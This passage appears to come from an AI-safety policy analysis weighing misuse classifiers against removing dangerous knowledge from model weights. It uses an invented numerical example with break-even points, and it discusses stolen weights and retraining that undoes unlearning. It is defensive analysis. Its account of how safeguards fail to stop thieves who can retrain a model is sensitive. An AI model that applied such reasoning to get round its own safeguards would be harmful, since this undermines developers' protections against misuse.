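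Good existing safeguards also favor removal, because they leave less for another classifier to prevent. If G were 0.5 instead of 2.3, removal would be better once q passed 3%, even compared with the classifier that prevents 90%. Removal also becomes more favorable when the model is more dangerous, and doubling U while G stays at 2.3 lowers the break-even point to 6.7%. A developer with weak classifiers and a modest model should usually improve the classifiers first. Developers should consider removing knowledge from the weights when a very capable model already has strong safeguards.

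Who makes up q matters as well as how large it is. Anthropic's contractors could converse with the models but had no copy of the weights to retrain. Even unlearning that someone who stole the weights could easily reverse would have reduced what the contractors could get from the models. If q consists of such thieves, only durable removal helps. When a quarter of attackers are thieves who can undo the removal, the classifier is the better project, with 3.4 extra attacks compared with 4.1 for removal.

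The removal step's 50% is the least well supported number in this comparison. In the invented example, halving the uplift for someone with an unguarded model would mean raising the work from 800 hours to about 1,060. The studies measured test scores and how well models predict text, not hours of work, and a model could lose a third of its advantage on a quiz without slowing an attacker at all. To estimate r, a developer would have to repeat its uplift trials with two helpful-only models, one filtered and one not, and then again after a red team had retrained the filtered one. Training two frontier models would be very expensive, but a developer could start with smaller ones and check whether the difference grows with size.

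A developer can add a classifier within weeks, but filtering has to wait for the next training run, so the developer has to decide whether to filter based on a forecast of how dangerous the model will be and how likely someone is to steal it. If the developer knows of an unguarded route, closing it should come before either project. Removal is most valuable for the part of q that nobody knows how to close, such as theft by the most capable states and gaps the developer hasn't found.
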